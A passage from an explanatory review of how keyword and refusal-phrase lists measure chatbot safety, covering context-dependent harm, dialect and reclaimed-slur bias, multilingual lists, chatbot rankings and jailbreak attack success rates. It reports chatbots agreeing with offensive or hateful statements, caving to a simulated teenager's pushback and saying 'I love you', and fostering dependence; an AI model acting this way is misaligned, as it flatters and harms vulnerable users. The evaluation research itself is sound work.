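DiaSafety also compared two chatbots, both long obsolete, and showed that ignoring context can change which one looks safer. The researchers gave each chatbot messages chosen to provoke unsafe replies. The largest version of DialoGPT looked safer than the largest version of Blenderbot when the replies were judged alone, with 6.7% unsafe against 9.4%. When the messages were taken into account, DialoGPT did worse in all five categories. For example, when a message involved a risk to the user's health, DialoGPT ignored or aggravated the risk in 40% of its replies, against 7% for Blenderbot.

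### Harm that depends on more than one message

The message before the reply may not be enough context either. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had Gemini rate 5,657 of the ChatGPT health conversations with and without relevant information, such as an illness, that the same person had revealed in earlier conversations. Adding this information raised the share rated high-risk from 29% to 45%. Of the conversations that had looked low-risk without it, 26% became high-risk.

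In one case, ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises for muscle tone, which is ordinary gym advice, to someone who had had surgery on the small intestine. In another, it encouraged a user to lower their guard and grow closer to a relative who, according to an earlier conversation, had abused them as a child.

Some of the increase might come from the instructions, which allowed Gemini to take off a point for vulnerable users. But its separate ratings of the harm's likelihood and severity also rose, and the instructions for those were the same both times. The increase is probably real, though its exact size depends on one model's judgment.

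Harm can also build up gradually. A lonely user might talk to a chatbot every night and be told each time, "I'm always here for you." This is kind the first time, but by the fortieth night, when the user has just cancelled another dinner with friends, it may be helping them to withdraw. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes the risk in mental health conversations as dependence that forms through long-term comfort, with no single obvious violation. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, likewise argue that repeated emotional reinforcement can escalate distress without any toxic language, and that toxicity filters miss it.

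The chatbot that gave in and diagnosed depression was one of many in *SAFE-Teen*. Whenever a chatbot set a limit, the researchers copied the conversation and continued it in different ways, with a language model playing the teenager. Without added safety instructions, chatbots failed more often when the teenager pushed back than when the teenager accepted the limit. The difference was 11.8 percentage points for mental health diagnoses and 9.7 for advice on medication.

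In one of these conversations, a simulated 14-year-old who has talked to the chatbot every night for ten months asks GPT-5.6 Luna to say "I love you". It declines several times, then says it. Seven of its 15 replies contain the phrase, and a count of the phrase gives all seven the same weight. In three of them it simply says "I love you", but in two it is refusing to say the words, in one it is playing a role, and in one it is explaining that it can only repeat them.

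### What the usual repairs fix

Matching whole words avoids hits inside other words, and matching longer phrases avoids many double meanings, but both miss variant forms and wordings. A more flexible method is to search for two word stems in the same sentence. *Identifying Suicide Ideation and Suicidal Attempts in a Psychiatric Clinical Research Database* searched for "suicid" and "ideat" with any endings, even if other words came between them. The aim was to find patients with any record of suicidal thoughts, so a mention of past thoughts was a correct match, though it would be a false alarm in a search for current ones.

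Negation rules have a long history in medicine, because doctors write down what patients don't have. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* describes a well-known one, NegEx, which uses three lists: phrases that negate what follows ("no signs of"), phrases that negate what comes before ("unlikely"), and phrases that only look like negations. The rule must also specify how far a negation reaches. A simplified version in *A Novel Technique to Identify Intimate Partner Violence in a Hospital Setting* cancels every word from the negation to the next stopping point, such as a period. In "Patient denies drug, alcohol use and intimate partner violence", it correctly cancels all three problems.

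Zhong, Karlson and colleagues (2018) tested such rules in *Screening pregnant women for suicidal behavior in electronic medical records*. They found 1,120 women whose notes contained a suicide-related term but who had no diagnostic code for suicidal behavior. Their software checked whether each mention was affirmed, current and about the patient herself, and kept the 486 women for whom at least a quarter of the mentions passed. One of the researchers then read 100 records from each group and confirmed suicidal behavior in 30% of the sampled women the software had kept and 1% of those it had dropped.

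By these figures, the rules raised precision from about 14% to 30% and lost only about 4% of the true cases, though the 4% is uncertain because it rests on a single case in 100 records. Even with the rules, 70% of the remaining flags were wrong. The software missed the negation in "suicidal behavior: denied" because it came after a colon. It also treated some old attempts as current, attributed a father's threats to the patient, and counted warnings about what to do *if* suicidal thoughts appeared.

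Chatbots write in fuller sentences than doctors do, so some of these errors should be rarer. But negation rules can also make a word list miss harmful text. If a chatbot writes, "I don't want to judge, so here is her home address", a rule that cancels every match between "don't" and the period will cancel the match on "home address".

Exception lists have the same weakness. A program can skip text inside quotation marks so that it doesn't flag a chatbot for quoting a novel, but Gligorić and colleagues point out that people writing online often leave the marks out. Chatbots punctuate more consistently, but they also put quotation marks around a threatening message that a user has asked them to draft, so the program would skip that too. Skipping medical topics would remove the false alarm about naloxone, but the program would then miss bad advice about drugs.

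We can try these repairs on the refusal that scored 30. Whole-word matching removes "harm", because the word in the text is "harmful". A negation rule removes "address", which follows "cannot". "Illegal" still counts, because no negation comes before it in its sentence. An exception for replies that contain a refusal phrase removes it too. The refusal is no longer rated riskier than the dangerous answer, but both now score 0, so the score doesn't distinguish them.

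Matching on the user's message as well is the only one of these repairs aimed at misses. DiaSafety tested this idea with classifiers instead of a word list. When Detoxify and Perspective were given the message together with the reply, they caught 58.5% and 62.3% of the unsafe replies, roughly ten times as many as when they were given the reply alone. But they also flagged 40% and 45% of the safe replies, up from 2% and 3%. Only about 55% of their flags were correct, and flagging replies at random would have been correct 45% of the time, because 45% of the replies in the dataset were unsafe. The user's language probably triggered many of the flags. If someone writes, "My ex says I'm a worthless idiot. Is he right?", the combined text contains the insult whether the chatbot answers "No" or "Probably".

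A stricter rule could require a listed term in the message and a phrase of agreement in the reply. This might work for toxic agreement, since a classifier that looked for signs of agreement labelled that category of DiaSafety with 93% accuracy. The rule would still miss the exchange with the parent of the feverish baby, because neither side uses a listed word. It also can't distinguish a "you're right" that refers to the insult from one that refers to the next sentence.

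The repairs work fairly well on the conversation with the 14-year-old. A negation rule drops the two refusals, and ignoring quoted text drops two more replies, although one of those, the role-play, is arguably already a failure by the chatbot. The three bare declarations are still flagged. But this depends on someone having thought to put "I love you" on the list, and the same rules would also flag a chatbot for translating "je t'aime".

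## Whose speech does a word list misjudge?

Some false alarms can affect anyone, such as when a list flags "kill" in a reply about a frozen program. Others fall mainly on particular groups, because the listed words are part of how those people talk or what they ask about. Slang, dialect, reclaimed terms and languages other than English all cause uneven errors, so a chatbot's score depends partly on who is using it.

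### How such words get into a chatbot's replies

A chatbot often needs words on the list to do what the user asks. If someone asks what the Q in LGBTQ stands for, the answer includes "queer", which began as an insult. An answer about where same-sex couples can adopt contains "sex", which is on the public list of "dirty, naughty" words that Dinan and colleagues used. A user in Manchester may want German dialogue about smoking translated into British slang, in which the natural word for a cigarette is an American slur for gay men. People may also ask a chatbot to tidy up a post in which they use a reclaimed term for themselves.

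*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports that language models can also adjust their style to a user's dialect. When asked questions in African American English, a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safeguards gave explanations that were even easier to read than the normal version's. A lower reading level doesn't necessarily involve slang, though.

Some parts of training push chatbots towards standard English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score candidate replies during training. The models were about 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on African American English, and they often scored the mainstream version of a text higher. So listed words probably get into replies more through quotation, translation and the topic than through the chatbot copying a user's dialect, unless the user asks it to talk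 like them.

### What a blocklist removed from the web

Some of the best evidence on plain word lists comes from C4, a very large collection of English web pages used to train language models. Its makers removed every page that contained any word from that same public list, originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge and colleagues (2021) examined the removed pages in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*.

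Of 100,000 discarded pages sorted by topic, only 31% were in clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters were about science, medicine, law and politics. Of the identity terms searched for, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on a discarded page. In a manually read sample of discarded pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

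The filter removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

Some of the removed pages surely were offensive, so these aren't false-positive rates. The 42% may also be too high. Dodge and colleagues identified dialects with a model trained on word patterns in tweets, and it may have classified some pages as African American English partly because they contained blocklisted words. But real differences in offensiveness are unlikely to explain a nearly sevenfold gap.

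### Equal harm, unequal scores

An invented example shows how such a gap affects a word-list metric. Two groups of users each get 20,000 replies from the same chatbot, and 1% of the replies to each group are harmful. The list flags 40% of the harmful replies in each group. Its false-positive rate is 0.5% for group A and 3% for group B, whose everyday vocabulary overlaps more with the list.

| | Group A | Group B |
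|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful replies flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 99 | 594 |
| All flagged replies | 179 | 674 |
| Share of replies flagged | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Precision | 45% | 12% |

Both groups are equally safe, but the chatbot looks almost four times as harmful for group B. If *p* is the prevalence of harm, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

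$$\text{share flagged} = rp + f(1-p)$$

The distortion is worst for a chatbot that rarely does harm. As *p* shrinks, the ratio between the groups' scores approaches the ratio of their false-positive rates, which is 6 here. If 0.1% of replies were harmful, group B's score would be 5.6 times group A's.

Unequal false-positive rates can also hide a real difference. If the share of harmful replies to group A rose sevenfold, to 7%, the list would flag 3.3% of all replies to that group, still slightly less than group B's 3.4%. Anyone relying on the metric would still wrongly conclude that group B was receiving more harmful replies.

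Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Two companies could deploy identical models and get different scores because one has more customers from group B. That company could lower its score by making the chatbot avoid the group's words and topics, but the chatbot would then dodge customers' questions about their own lives.

### Classifiers can learn the same mistakes

Many classifiers have learned to make the same mistakes as word lists, even though they can take the rest of the sentence into account.

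Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained one classifier on each of two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers. The first classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The second wrongly marked 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. The real gap may be wider, because the crowd workers' labels determined which tweets counted as harmless, and the workers also tended to rate African American English as offensive.

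Overall accuracy concealed this gap. The first classifier correctly classified 94.3% of the tweets in African American English but only 87.5% of those in White-aligned English. Most of the African American English tweets in that collection were labeled "offensive", so a classifier that tended to call them offensive was usually counted as correct. The collection's creators had found their tweets by searching for terms from Hatebase, an online database of hate speech terms, so a classifier trained on this data is partly a product of a word list.

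In an example from Sap and colleagues, the Perspective service gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of African American English understand both as harmless. A word list that includes "ass" would also flag the second sentence.

In one experiment, human raters who were told nothing about dialect said that 42.5% of tweets in African American English could offend someone. When the instructions named the dialect and asked raters to consider it, the figure fell to 33.1%. Human labels are therefore part of the cause of the bias, and a fairly simple change to the instructions reduces it.

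*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews later studies in which dialect alone, without any mention of race, made text more likely to be flagged as harmful. A classifier could flag a dialect more often simply because its training data included little of it. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of safety filters for image generators, controls for this by adding random typos to standard English prompts until an automatic measure rates them as different from the originals as the dialect versions are. If a filter flags the dialect more often than the typos, unfamiliar text can't be the whole explanation.

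### Swearing and reclaimed terms

Classifiers have handled ordinary swearing much better than reclaimed slurs. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested four classifiers on 3,728 short sentences. They correctly classified 98% to 100% of the 100 sentences with harmless profanity, such as swearing about forgotten keys, but only 18.5% to 39.5% of the 81 sentences in which speakers used reclaimed slurs. A list containing all these words would wrongly flag every sentence in both groups, so the classifiers improved on it far more for swearing than for reclaimed slurs.

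SiftNinja, a commercial tool, did the worst of the four on reclaimed slurs. It missed 91% of the hateful sentences in the whole test, yet it flagged over 80% of the reclaimed uses. The word also affected which community a classifier misjudged. All four did fairly well on the b-word but were almost always wrong on reclaimed uses of a slur for gay men.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, studied reclaimed LGBTQ terms in more detail. They collected tweets in which non-binary people used such terms without hostility but which Detoxify had rated highly toxic. They replaced the terms with gaps to make 109 templates, then filled the gaps with different slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged whether each sentence would be harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and whether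 it would be if the author did not.

The annotators judged 15.5% of the sentences harmful when the speaker was a member of the group and 82.4% harmful when the speaker was an outsider. The choice of slur mattered far less, explaining at most 5% of the variation in their judgments. A word list contains only words, so for these sentences it has very little of the information the annotators used.

Telling language models who had written a sentence helped only somewhat. Without that information, 18% of GPT-3.5's flags and 19% of Llama 2's were correct when the author was a member of the group, compared with about 15% for flagging at random. Adding the author's identity and some worked examples raised GPT-3.5's figure to 31% and Llama 2's to 40%.

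Those models are long out of date. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four newer general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o, and four systems built for moderation on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. The models agreed poorly with the majority view of community members, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed use, partly because it was built to judge requests to a chatbot rather than posts.

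Part of the low agreement comes from the human labels, which are from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026). For the n-word, the annotators agreed no better than chance on whether a use was reclaimed. Even an excellent model could not agree closely with a majority vote that is mostly noise. For the b-word, the annotators agreed somewhat more, and the models also did better.

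Better instructions don't clearly solve the problem. Chance and Chang added a line to the policy of ShieldGemma, another moderation system, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score for recognizing reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but mostly because it flagged less of everything, including hostile uses. GPT-4o and the other systems in this test date from about 2024, and today's best models may well do better.

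### Languages other than English

A translated word list can catch a several times larger share of toxic text in one language than in another. In *RTP-LX*, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2025) tested Toxicity-200, a word list that people had translated into many languages. They had native speakers adapt about 1,000 toxic English prompts into 27 other languages and add some culture-specific ones. The list flagged 24.3% of the toxic prompts on average, from 10% in Japanese to 46% in Thai.

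If those rates carried over to a chatbot's replies, and 2% of its replies were toxic in both languages, the list would flag 0.2% of all replies in Japanese and 0.9% in Thai. The Thai version would look more than four times as toxic because the list misses a larger share of the toxic replies in Japanese.

The list did worse on the culture-specific prompts, by about 8 percentage points on average. This is expected, since de Wynter and colleagues had asked for prompts without profanity. In Thailand, for example, a question about what a monarch does can lead to an answer that some readers find offensive even though every word is polite.

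Toxicity-200 flagged almost none of the harmless texts in any of the languages, a result that favours word lists. But the writers had made those texts as inoffensive as possible, so they are a poor test of how the list treats slang or reclaimed terms.

How well systems recognize reclaimed terms also differs by language. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 19 teams built systems to recognize reclaimed LGBTQ terms in social media posts. The dataset contained 4,983 posts labelled by 165 annotators. Each system's score was the average of its F1 for reclaimed uses and its F1 for all others. The best systems using only the text scored 0.90 in Italian, 0.78 in Spanish and 0.64 in English.

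English came last, which is unusual. Only 147 of the 1,711 English posts were reclaimed uses, so there were few examples to learn from, and annotators agreed with one another far less on the English posts than on the Italian ones. The Italian words were also easier to tell apart, because some were almost always reclaimed and others almost never.

The organizers expected the writers' profile descriptions to help, since reclamation depends on who is speaking. More than half of the systems that used them did worse than without them, and the largest gain was about 0.03. Many profiles contained phrases like "Music lover", which were of no use to the systems. A chatbot company that hoped to fix its word list by looking up who the user is would probably have the same trouble, in addition to the privacy problem.

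### How lists age

New slang appears after a list is finished, and people who expect a filter replace listed words with innocent-looking ones. Maintainers can add a new term only after they notice it, so the list is always somewhat behind. Tests also become outdated. Röttger and colleagues point out that *HateCheck* is static and can't show how well a classifier copes with changes in language.

An ageing word list can make a chatbot seem to improve. Suppose 5% of replies are harmful every year and a new list catches 40% of them, so it correctly flags 2% of all replies. If each year a tenth of the harmful replies it would still catch switch to unlisted words, it will correctly flag only about 1.2% of all replies after five years, with no change in harm. A newer chatbot has learned from more recent text, so it may also use more words that an old list lacks. When maintainers update a list, they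 should therefore recount the old replies with the new version before comparing years.

Words can also become more or less acceptable over time. Chance and colleagues note that the b-word now appears in the names of restaurants and a lip balm. A slur for gay men became less acceptable in the United States. It was common in entertainment in the early 2000s, but from the mid-2010s people increasingly recognized the harm it did. A list from 2003 and a list from 2018 could reasonably have disagreed about both words.

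Adding variant spellings doesn't always improve a word list. In the Italian test data from *MultiPRIDE*, a common slur for gay men was reclaimed in 43 of the 148 posts that used its usual masculine spelling, and every time it was written with two letters swapped. A maintainer who added the swapped spelling to catch evasion would have added only false alarms in this data. But the organizers selected posts containing words like "pride" and "rainbow", so hostile uses of the swapped spelling may exist elsewhere.

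### When the speaker is a machine

Some users will find a reclaimed term offensive from a machine, whatever the intent. A chatbot doesn't belong to the group and has no history of being called the name. Dorn and colleagues' annotators judged 82.4% of the sentences harmful when the author was an outsider. If we treat a chatbot as an outsider too, flagging it for casually using such a term may often be correct. But the annotators were judging human authors, and people may react differently to software.

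*Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) compared how speakers of African American English responded to a chatbot that wrote in their dialect and one that wrote standard English. They preferred the standard one and relied on it more, possibly because they saw the imitation as an intrusion on Black cultural space. Participants in a parallel study with queer slang had no strong preference, so the reaction seems to depend on the community.

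But a chatbot often has good reasons to use a slur without adopting it. Dorn and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to object to an outsider's use of a slur when the outsider was quoting someone, answering an attack, or discussing the slur or the identity behind it. A chatbot explaining what "queer" means is discussing the word in this way. When a chatbot edits a user's own post, the user is arguably the speaker. A word list does not distinguish any of these uses from addressing a stranger with a slur.

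### Who should decide what goes on a list?

The people a word targets seem best placed to judge its use, but they don't always agree with each other. *MultiPRIDE* started from HurtLex and expanded its terms in consultation with the LGBTQ community, which is better than borrowing a list made for autocomplete. Chance and colleagues had 21 people label posts containing a slur for a community they belonged to. Their agreement never rose above 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The annotators were recruited through groups for AI researchers, and the wider communities may well disagree even more.

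Perspective's scores in effect treated Black users who wrote the n-word as outsiders, an assumption that was unstated and may have been unintended. On average, its score for a post with the word differed from the share of annotators who wanted the post reported by 0.42 when they imagined a Black author, but by only 0.14 when they imagined an outsider.

How much annotators disagree also depends on what they are asked. Annotators in Dorn and colleagues' study had an agreement score (kappa) of 0.76, perhaps because they worked from a detailed written definition of harm. Chance and colleagues gave people no training and asked whether they themselves would want a post reported. Anyone writing a word list should therefore define the harm before asking people about particular words.

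A word list can only include or exclude a term, so it can't represent a community that is split 60 to 40 over it. A chatbot that tutors children and one that supports gay teenagers may also need different lists. For disputed terms, evaluators can compute the metric with and without them and publish both results. If two chatbots change places, their ranking depends on the list author's choices about those terms.

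## Do counts of offensive words rank chatbots as human raters do?

A word list that misses most harm could still be useful for comparing chatbots if it ranked them correctly. In 2020, researchers at Facebook AI scored several chatbots with a word list, a classifier and human raters, so we can compare the rankings. The chatbots are long obsolete, but the study is still one of the most direct tests of the question.

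### Five chatbots, four rankings

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, took 2,000 conversations from Reddit and had each chatbot write the next reply. They calculated the share of replies that contained a term from a list of offensive words and phrases, and the share that a classifier flagged as unsafe. For the human test, three people judged each reply the chatbots wrote to 180 other conversations, in which crowd workers had tried to goad a chatbot into saying something offensive.

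The published version, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), adds a second human test with 180 comments from a Wikipedia dataset about personal attacks. These comments were not written to trap a chatbot.

GPT-2 is a general language model from OpenAI. BlenderBot, Facebook's chatbot, was trained on Reddit and then on politer conversations between crowd workers, while the "Reddit model" was trained only on Reddit. DialoGPT, from Microsoft, was also trained on Reddit. It appears twice because Xu and colleagues also tested it with a minimum reply length.

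| Chatbot | Listed word (Reddit) | Classifier flag (Reddit) | Humans say OK (adversarial) | Humans say OK (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 0.1% | 21.4% | 52.8% | 68.3% |
| DialoGPT, longer replies | 0.2% | 10.0% | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| BlenderBot | 1.7% | 10.0% | 55.0% | 67.8% |
| Reddit model | 4.9% | 19.3% | 57.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-2 | 5.7% | 8.0% | 59.4% | 54.4% |

DialoGPT ranks first by the word list and last by the classifier. The human raters ranked it last on the adversarial conversations but first on the Wikipedia comments.

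A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The word list's ranking of the chatbots correlates with the raters' ranking at −0.4 on the adversarial conversations and +0.7 on the Wikipedia comments. The classifier's ranking correlates with the raters' at about +0.7 and −0.8, respectively. With only five chatbots, any of these correlations could be due to chance.

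The ratings are also noisy. With 180 replies per chatbot, two chatbots must differ by about 10 percentage points before the gap is clearly more than chance. On the adversarial conversations, the best and worst differ by only 8.9 points. On the Wikipedia comments, DialoGPT beats GPT-2 by 13.9 points. This difference is probably real and agrees with the list, which flags about 2 in 2,000 replies from DialoGPT and 114 in 2,000 from GPT-2. The gap in the list's counts is too large to be chance, but it measures only vocabulary.

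The adversarial test may also have been unfair to BlenderBot. Xu and colleagues drew its conversations equally from six chatbots, and the five they name are all versions of BlenderBot. The crowd workers had therefore been looking for BlenderBot's particular weaknesses.

These five chatbots can't settle the question. Better evidence comes from a version of BlenderBot that Xu and colleagues trained to change the subject when a conversation turned offensive ("How about we talk about Piccadilly Circus?"). It used listed words in 0.2% of its Reddit replies, about as rarely as DialoGPT. But on the adversarial conversations, raters found 75.6% of its replies OK, compared with 52.8% for DialoGPT, a gap far too large to be chance. The raters saw different conversations from those scored with the list, which could explain part of the disagreement between the list and the raters.

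### Why DialoGPT rarely used listed words

DialoGPT's training data left out many offensive Reddit forums, as well as replies that matched a phrase on a large blocklist (*DialoGPT*, 2019). The chatbot therefore had little chance to learn the words on such lists, but it could still learn to be offensive in ordinary words. When one person said they made fun of old people because old people are gross, DialoGPT replied, "They are gross." When another described going to the park to steal things, it replied, "That sounds like fun."

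Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, measured how much a word list misses. DialoGPT and GPT-3, a larger OpenAI model, each replied to 2,000 Reddit threads. Five crowd workers judged each reply, and it counted as offensive if at least two said so. By this standard, 179 of DialoGPT's replies and 389 of GPT-3's were offensive. The researchers then searched these offensive replies for 378 "bad" words, phrases and patterns, and found at least one in 39.6% of GPT-3's but only 3.35% of DialoGPT's.

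The list would thus catch about 154 offensive replies from GPT-3 and 6 from DialoGPT. It ranks the two models correctly here, but it turns a twofold difference into one of about 26 to 1. If every DialoGPT reply had been offensive and the same 3.35% had contained a listed term, the list would have caught 67, still less than half of GPT-3's 154.

Other developers have filtered their data in the same way. *GODEL* (2022) describes a dialogue model whose developers filtered Reddit data partly by blocking words. They acknowledge that toxic text without overtly offensive words remained. C4, the collection of web pages discussed above, was filtered with the same public list that Dinan and colleagues later used to score chatbots. A model trained mainly on C4 would probably score well on that measure even if it was no safer than other models.

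### Four chatbots on similar conversations

Baheti and colleagues also ran a comparison that avoids some of the problems with the Facebook study. They scored four chatbots automatically on 500 Reddit threads that ended in an offensive comment, and had two annotators judge replies to a sample of 250 offensive threads. The annotators agreed well on what was offensive (kappa of 0.76), and a third person settled their disagreements.

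Two of the chatbots were modified versions of DialoGPT. The researchers retrained one only on safe replies that took no side. They trained the other with labels for safe and neutral replies, then used those labels to steer its replies.

| Chatbot | Listed word | Classifier flag | Humans say offensive | Humans say it agrees with the offensive comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained DialoGPT | 4.0% | 18.2% | 18.4% | 17.2% |
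| DialoGPT | 5.6% | 29.6% | 26.0% | 21.2% |
| BlenderBot | 7.8% | 19.6% | 13.6% | 26.0% |
| Steered DialoGPT | 8.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 21.6% |

The rank correlation between the list and the human judgments of offensiveness is zero. The classifier does better, with only the top two chatbots in the wrong order. The raters found DialoGPT almost twice as offensive as BlenderBot, a difference too large to be chance. DialoGPT scores slightly better than BlenderBot on the list, but that margin could easily be chance, so it is fairer to say that the list failed to detect the difference than that it reversed it.

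The human ranking also depends on the question. BlenderBot was the least offensive of the four chatbots, but it agreed with offensive comments most often, with openings like "I know right?", so it would rank last for someone concerned mainly with this yea-sayer effect.

### Banning the words on the list

Xu and colleagues tried to make BlenderBot safer by blocking listed words and phrases as it wrote. They did this once with the list they used for scoring and once with a list from Carnegie Mellon University.

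| BlenderBot version | Listed word | Classifier flag |
|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 1.7% | 10.0% |
| Scoring list blocked | 0% | 9.1% |
| Carnegie Mellon list blocked | 0% | 7.9% |

Blocking the words on the scoring list guaranteed the chatbot a score of zero on that list, but the classifier's count of unsafe replies in 2,000 fell only from about 200 to 182 or 158. Xu and colleagues concluded that the chatbot still produced unsafe replies using only words that weren't on the lists, and dropped the method.

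No one rated the blocked versions' replies, so this result relies on the classifier, which also makes many mistakes. But blocking made BlenderBot safe only if nearly all of the classifier's remaining flags were false alarms, which seems unlikely given how the raters judged the unblocked version.

### A list can detect a hostile chatbot

Word lists did much better when a chatbot became far worse. Xu and colleagues trained smaller models to write in a chosen style, such as calm or hostile, and compared them with the same kind of model with no set style. People rated three of the versions on the 180 adversarial conversations.

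| Style | Listed word | Classifier flag | Humans say OK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2.0% | 3.8% | 60.0% |
| None | 4.2% | 16.1% | 62.2% |
| Hostile | 39.1% | 81.4% | 21.1% |

The hostile style raised the list's count ninefold, and the share of replies that raters found OK fell by two thirds. A company that counted offensive words every hour would have noticed a change like this at once, and could have caught a failure like Tay's the same way.

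The calm style halved the list's count and cut the classifier's by three quarters, but raters saw no improvement. The tools scored replies on ordinary Reddit threads, where calm replies may well have been better, so they weren't necessarily wrong. But the raters' finding makes a fall from 4% to 2% weak evidence that a chatbot has become safer under pressure.

The list and the classifier also identified different hostile-sounding styles as the worst. An "angry" style used listed words in 55.8% of replies and a "cruel" one in 37.2%, but the classifier flagged 65.7% of the angry replies and 85.9% of the cruel ones. Perhaps angry replies contain more swearing and cruel ones more insults in ordinary words. People did not rate either style, so we don't know which tool was closer to human judgment.

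### What happened when *SAFETYKIT* tested its own tools

The toolkit by Dinan and colleagues includes a word list, a classifier and the Perspective toxicity service. The researchers tested all three on 500 labelled messages that people and chatbots wrote in adversarial conversations. Their percentages imply that 217 of the messages were unsafe and give the following counts.

| Tool | Messages flagged | Flagged correctly | Precision | Recall |
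|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 16 | 15 | 94% | 7% |
| Perspective | 91 | 75 | 82% | 35% |
| Classifier | 152 | 107 | 70% | 49% |

The list was almost always right when it flagged a message, but it missed 202 of the 217 unsafe messages. Its overall accuracy was 59.4%, while a program that never flagged anything would have scored 56.6%.

Dinan and colleagues also ran their tools on chatbot replies to the same 180 adversarial conversations that Xu and colleagues had used for their human test. The contexts therefore match, although the replies were new and the settings may have differed. The word list flagged one reply from DialoGPT, two from BlenderBot and six from GPT-2. The earlier raters had found 47%, 45% and 41% of these chatbots' replies not OK. The list and the raters rank the chatbots in opposite orders, but the differences between the human ratings are within chance and the list's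 counts are tiny. A clearer problem is that the list flagged only about 1% of the replies from DialoGPT and BlenderBot, while the raters had found almost half of those chatbots' replies not OK.

Using a classifier would not have corrected the order in this case, because both the classifier and Perspective ranked the three chatbots in the same order as the list, with GPT-2 worst. On the Reddit conversations, the Facebook study's classifier had ranked GPT-2 best. The choice of test conversations can evidently change a ranking as much as the choice of tool.

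When five chatbots replied to 180 harmless messages, the word list flagged no replies from four of them, so it couldn't rank those four. It flagged two replies from the fifth, Kuki, which follows hand-written rules. On other messages, the Kuki replies that all the tools flagged had often just repeated what the user said.

Counting words did no better at measuring whether a chatbot agrees with hateful statements. Dinan and colleagues compared several automatic measures with their own judgments of 75 replies. VADER, a sentiment program based largely on a word list, had a correlation of only 0.22 with those judgments. The correlation was −0.09 for a search for negations such as "don't" and 0.61 for a classifier that also read the preceding message. Over half of DialoGPT's replies to the hateful statements began "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and went on to agree, but the search for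 negations would count them as disagreement.

### Newer chatbots

No published study seems to rank the chatbots of 2025 or 2026 by both offensive-word counts and human ratings. Luo recently tested a word list against human labels, but compared detectors rather than chatbots.

Recent comparisons of chatbots generally use methods other than word lists. *ShareChat* (2025), a study of real conversations from several chatbot platforms, used two classifiers, one of which flagged 3.2% of the chatbots' replies. On every platform it measured, users who wrote more toxic messages got more toxic replies, so here too a company's score depends partly on its customers. Context had a similar effect in the Facebook study, where BlenderBot used listed words in 1.7% of its replies to Reddit threads but in almost none of its replies to polite conversations between crowd workers.

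A count of offensive words probably couldn't rank chatbots on many current harms. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians judged four chatbots' answers to 222 questions. They found problems in 21.6% of the answers from Claude, 27.5% from Gemini, 31.5% from GPT-4o and 43.2% from Llama. The researchers didn't count offensive words, but chatbots of that generation rarely swear at patients, so all four would presumably have scored close to zero.

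Even when the aim is only to find offensive words, fixed lists may no longer be the best tool. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) tested a profanity-matching program and the Hatebase list for this task on online comments, and both did worse than GPT-4o mini.

Replacing the list with a better detector doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had language models label news comments that crowd workers had already rated. Ratings from Claude Haiku agreed with the crowd's better than those from Gemma, an open model from Google (a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26). Yet toxicity rose in the deeper replies of a thread according to Haiku's ratings, but fell according to the crowd's and Gemma's. This was mainly because Haiku tended to mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity, and deeper replies use it more.

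Word counts can agree well with human labels on a pooled sample and still produce errors like these. Anyone ranking chatbots by word counts should therefore have people label replies from each chatbot separately.

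## Does counting refusal phrases show whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests?

Current chatbots rarely swear, but they do decline requests, often in stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". When researchers search replies to harmful requests for such phrases, a reply with at least one counts as a refusal, and every other reply counts as compliance. In jailbreak research, the result is usually an attack success rate:

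$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{replies with no listed phrase}}{\text{all replies to harmful requests}}$$

With this kind of list a match is a good sign, and a reply counts as harmful because the program found nothing in it.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, or testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. Fourteen used lists of refusal phrases, often alongside other methods. Classifiers (39 papers) and LLM judges (35) were more common.

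Wan and colleagues themselves tested a list of 37 entries from a 2023 paper. Some entries, such as "I can't assist", rarely occur outside refusals. But the list also contains "never", "is not", "It must" and "As an", so a reply counts as a refusal if it warns the user never to leave a pan unattended or contains a sentence beginning "As an example".

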